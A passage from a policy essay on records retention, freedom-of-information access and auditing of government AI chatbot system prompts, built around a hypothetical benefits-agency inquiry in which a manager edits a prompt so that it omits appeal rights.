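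Change requests fall under the three-year rule, or the five-year rule if the change has a major impact. An official who regards a prompt edit as routine could destroy the request for it too early. The National Archives also lets agencies delete an "intermediary" record once they have used it to create the next one. Somebody could mistake last month's prompt for a draft of this month's and delete it as soon as the new one replaces it. An agency can prevent both errors by applying the five-year rule to every version that went live. The state benefits agency must follow its own state's records law, but it could adopt the same rule.

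The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, partly so that investigators can spot a substantial modification. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is short for a benefits case, since an appeal can easily take longer. As passed, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's proposed postponement, the duties would start by 2 December 2027 for systems that help to decide on benefits, and by 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

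Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires government departments to publish a description of the algorithmic tools they use in dealing with the public. The requirement is government policy, not a statute. Much of what the public knows about GOV.UK Chat comes from one of these descriptions, but they don't provide a history of changes. The one for GOV.UK Chat lists a model version that Amazon has since withdrawn in many regions, so the service has probably moved to another model.

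### Asking to see the prompt

FOIA gives anyone the right to request a US federal agency's records, including those a contractor maintains for the agency. The agency can withhold trade secrets and, in some cases, law enforcement techniques. FOIA should usually cover an agency's own system prompt, but it may not cover a developer's hidden instructions, because the agency may never have had a copy.

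Several British cases suggest what might happen to a request for a system prompt, although they concern what officials typed into chatbots or an office's general use of AI. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces Britain's freedom of information law, advises that the law covers prompts used for official work. If the AI tool stores past conversations, the ICO expects the public body to search them.

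Officials have still refused requests for ministers' prompts. In April 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) confirmed that it held four ministers' prompts but rejected a request for them as too burdensome. It also refused to release the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, citing the legal limit on costs because his official prompts were mixed with personal ones. A system prompt should be much easier to release because it is one document and normally contains no personal information.

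A department can't always withhold information by promising to publish it later. The Department for Work and Pensions withheld details of AI tools because it planned to publish transparency records about them, but ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2025) rejected that reason. However, an information request can't produce a record that nobody kept. In ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025), the regulator accepted that the Home Office probably held no information about its use of ChatGPT.

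The best argument for secrecy is that disclosure could help people cheat. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* describes a request by Thomas Elsbury, a tax specialist, about the use of language models to check claims for research tax relief. The tax authority, HMRC, first confirmed that it held relevant information, but later argued that it should have neither confirmed nor denied this. The ICO agreed that an answer would help fraudsters. Elsbury appealed, and in 2025 the tribunal ordered HMRC to say whether it held the information.

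Evasion is a serious concern for a fraud detection system, because a claimant who knew the threshold could stay just below it. It hardly applies to the benefits assistant, which explains rules that are already public. Even a secret scoring system can have a public list of changes. ICE could have kept all its point values secret and still announced that its tool would no longer recommend release, and nobody could have used that announcement to get a lower score.

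The security argument is stronger for some parts of a prompt than for others. An attacker could use the address of an internal database or the exact wording of a filter. The agency should keep passwords and addresses out of the prompt and can black out filter rules, but a line about appeals needs no such protection. If publishing the text immediately would be risky, the agency can publish its hash at once and the text after 30 days. The hash would prevent the agency from quietly rewriting the entry in the meantime.

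### An inquiry at the benefits agency

Suppose that on Monday 9 November 2026 a legal aid lawyer tells the benefits agency that two of her clients lost their food assistance and asked the assistant what to do, but it didn't mention an appeal. The agency hasn't started its daily test questions yet, and staff can still edit the prompt in a text box without any signatures.

The platform team first saves the live configuration, the conversations and the access logs, and then restores the approved prompt. Saving takes a few minutes, and about 20 more residents use the assistant for each hour the unapproved prompt stays live. If saving would take much longer, the team should switch the assistant off before saving the evidence. The team also stops all automatic deletion and tells the integrator and the cloud operator to do the same. If the agency kept network captures for only the 72 hours required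 of federal agencies, those from before Friday are already gone.

The state's inspector general takes over that day, because someone in the programme office may have made the edit. Her investigators find that the hash stored with each conversation changed at 4:10 p.m. on Tuesday 20 October, and that the change record has no entry for that time. The team restored the approved prompt at 11:10 a.m. on 9 November, so the altered prompt was live for almost 20 days. The investigators confirm that the prompt was the cause by asking the same questions about appeals under each configuration.

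The access log shows that a manager's account made the edit. She explains that the deputy director had phoned to complain about the number of hearings. He remembers the call differently, and no written record settles it.

About 9,900 conversations used the altered prompt. A search finds 300 from people whose benefit had stopped or shrunk, and staff who read them find that about 230 of those people weren't told about an appeal. Half of the 230 hadn't logged in, so the agency can't identify them.

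The agency therefore has to write to a larger group, everyone who received an adverse decision between 22 July and 9 November. Residents have 90 days to appeal, so anyone with a decision since 22 July could still have appealed when the edit went live. Many of them never used the assistant, and the original decision letters also mentioned appeals. The agency writes to them all anyway because an unnecessary letter costs only postage, and a resident who missed the deadline may have lost months of food assistance.

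Each letter gives the resident a new 90 days to appeal. If an appeal succeeds, the agency pays the missing benefit from the date it stopped. The state auditor checks a sample of the files, because an agency's own report that it has fixed the problem isn't enough. In the ICE case, Judge Hellerstein ordered the New York office to redo its custody decisions by 5 June 2020 and to report every week, but the office kept using the altered tool. His order covered people in detention on or after 10 April 2020, and many of the people ICE had detained since 2017 had presumably left by then.

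The inspector general publishes her report within 30 days. It includes the old and new wording, the dates, the number of residents affected and both accounts of the phone call. It also explains why the agency discovered the edit only after a lawyer complained, although five daily test questions would probably have caught it the next morning.

### Who can make a vendor answer

In this inquiry, the agency had most of the evidence. If the fault had been in the developer's model or the cloud operator's filter, the investigators would have needed documents from companies that might not want to supply them. A freedom of information request goes to the public body and can't force a vendor to answer questions. Several other bodies have stronger powers:

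| Body | What it can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Federal inspector general | Documents from contractors, by subpoena | Most can't compel a company's staff to testify |
| Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor | Contract records that it has a legal right to see | May not reach a developer with no government contract |
| State auditor or inspector general | Depends on state law, but often includes subpoenas | Enforcement is slower against a company in another state |
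| Court | Documents and sworn testimony, including from companies outside the case | Somebody has to sue, and the case may take years |
| EU market surveillance authority | Documentation and logs, and in some cases source code | Needs the high-risk rules to be in force |

Because the federal government pays for food assistance, the US Agriculture Department's inspector general could also investigate the benefits assistant.

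Sworn testimony can reveal facts that documents don't. When Judge Hellerstein ordered ICE to show how it had trained its officers to follow his injunction, the agency handed over heavily redacted emails and said that no training scripts existed. He had to order ICE to provide a witness before the plaintiffs got a clear admission that the altered tool was still in use.

The benefits agency can avoid some of these disputes through its contract. The contract should require the integrator to preserve its logs within 24 hours of a request, give the state auditor the same access as the agency, and make the engineers who worked on a change available for interview. It should also require the integrator to get the same commitments on logs and auditor access from its cloud operator, whose logs may be the only evidence of a changed filter.
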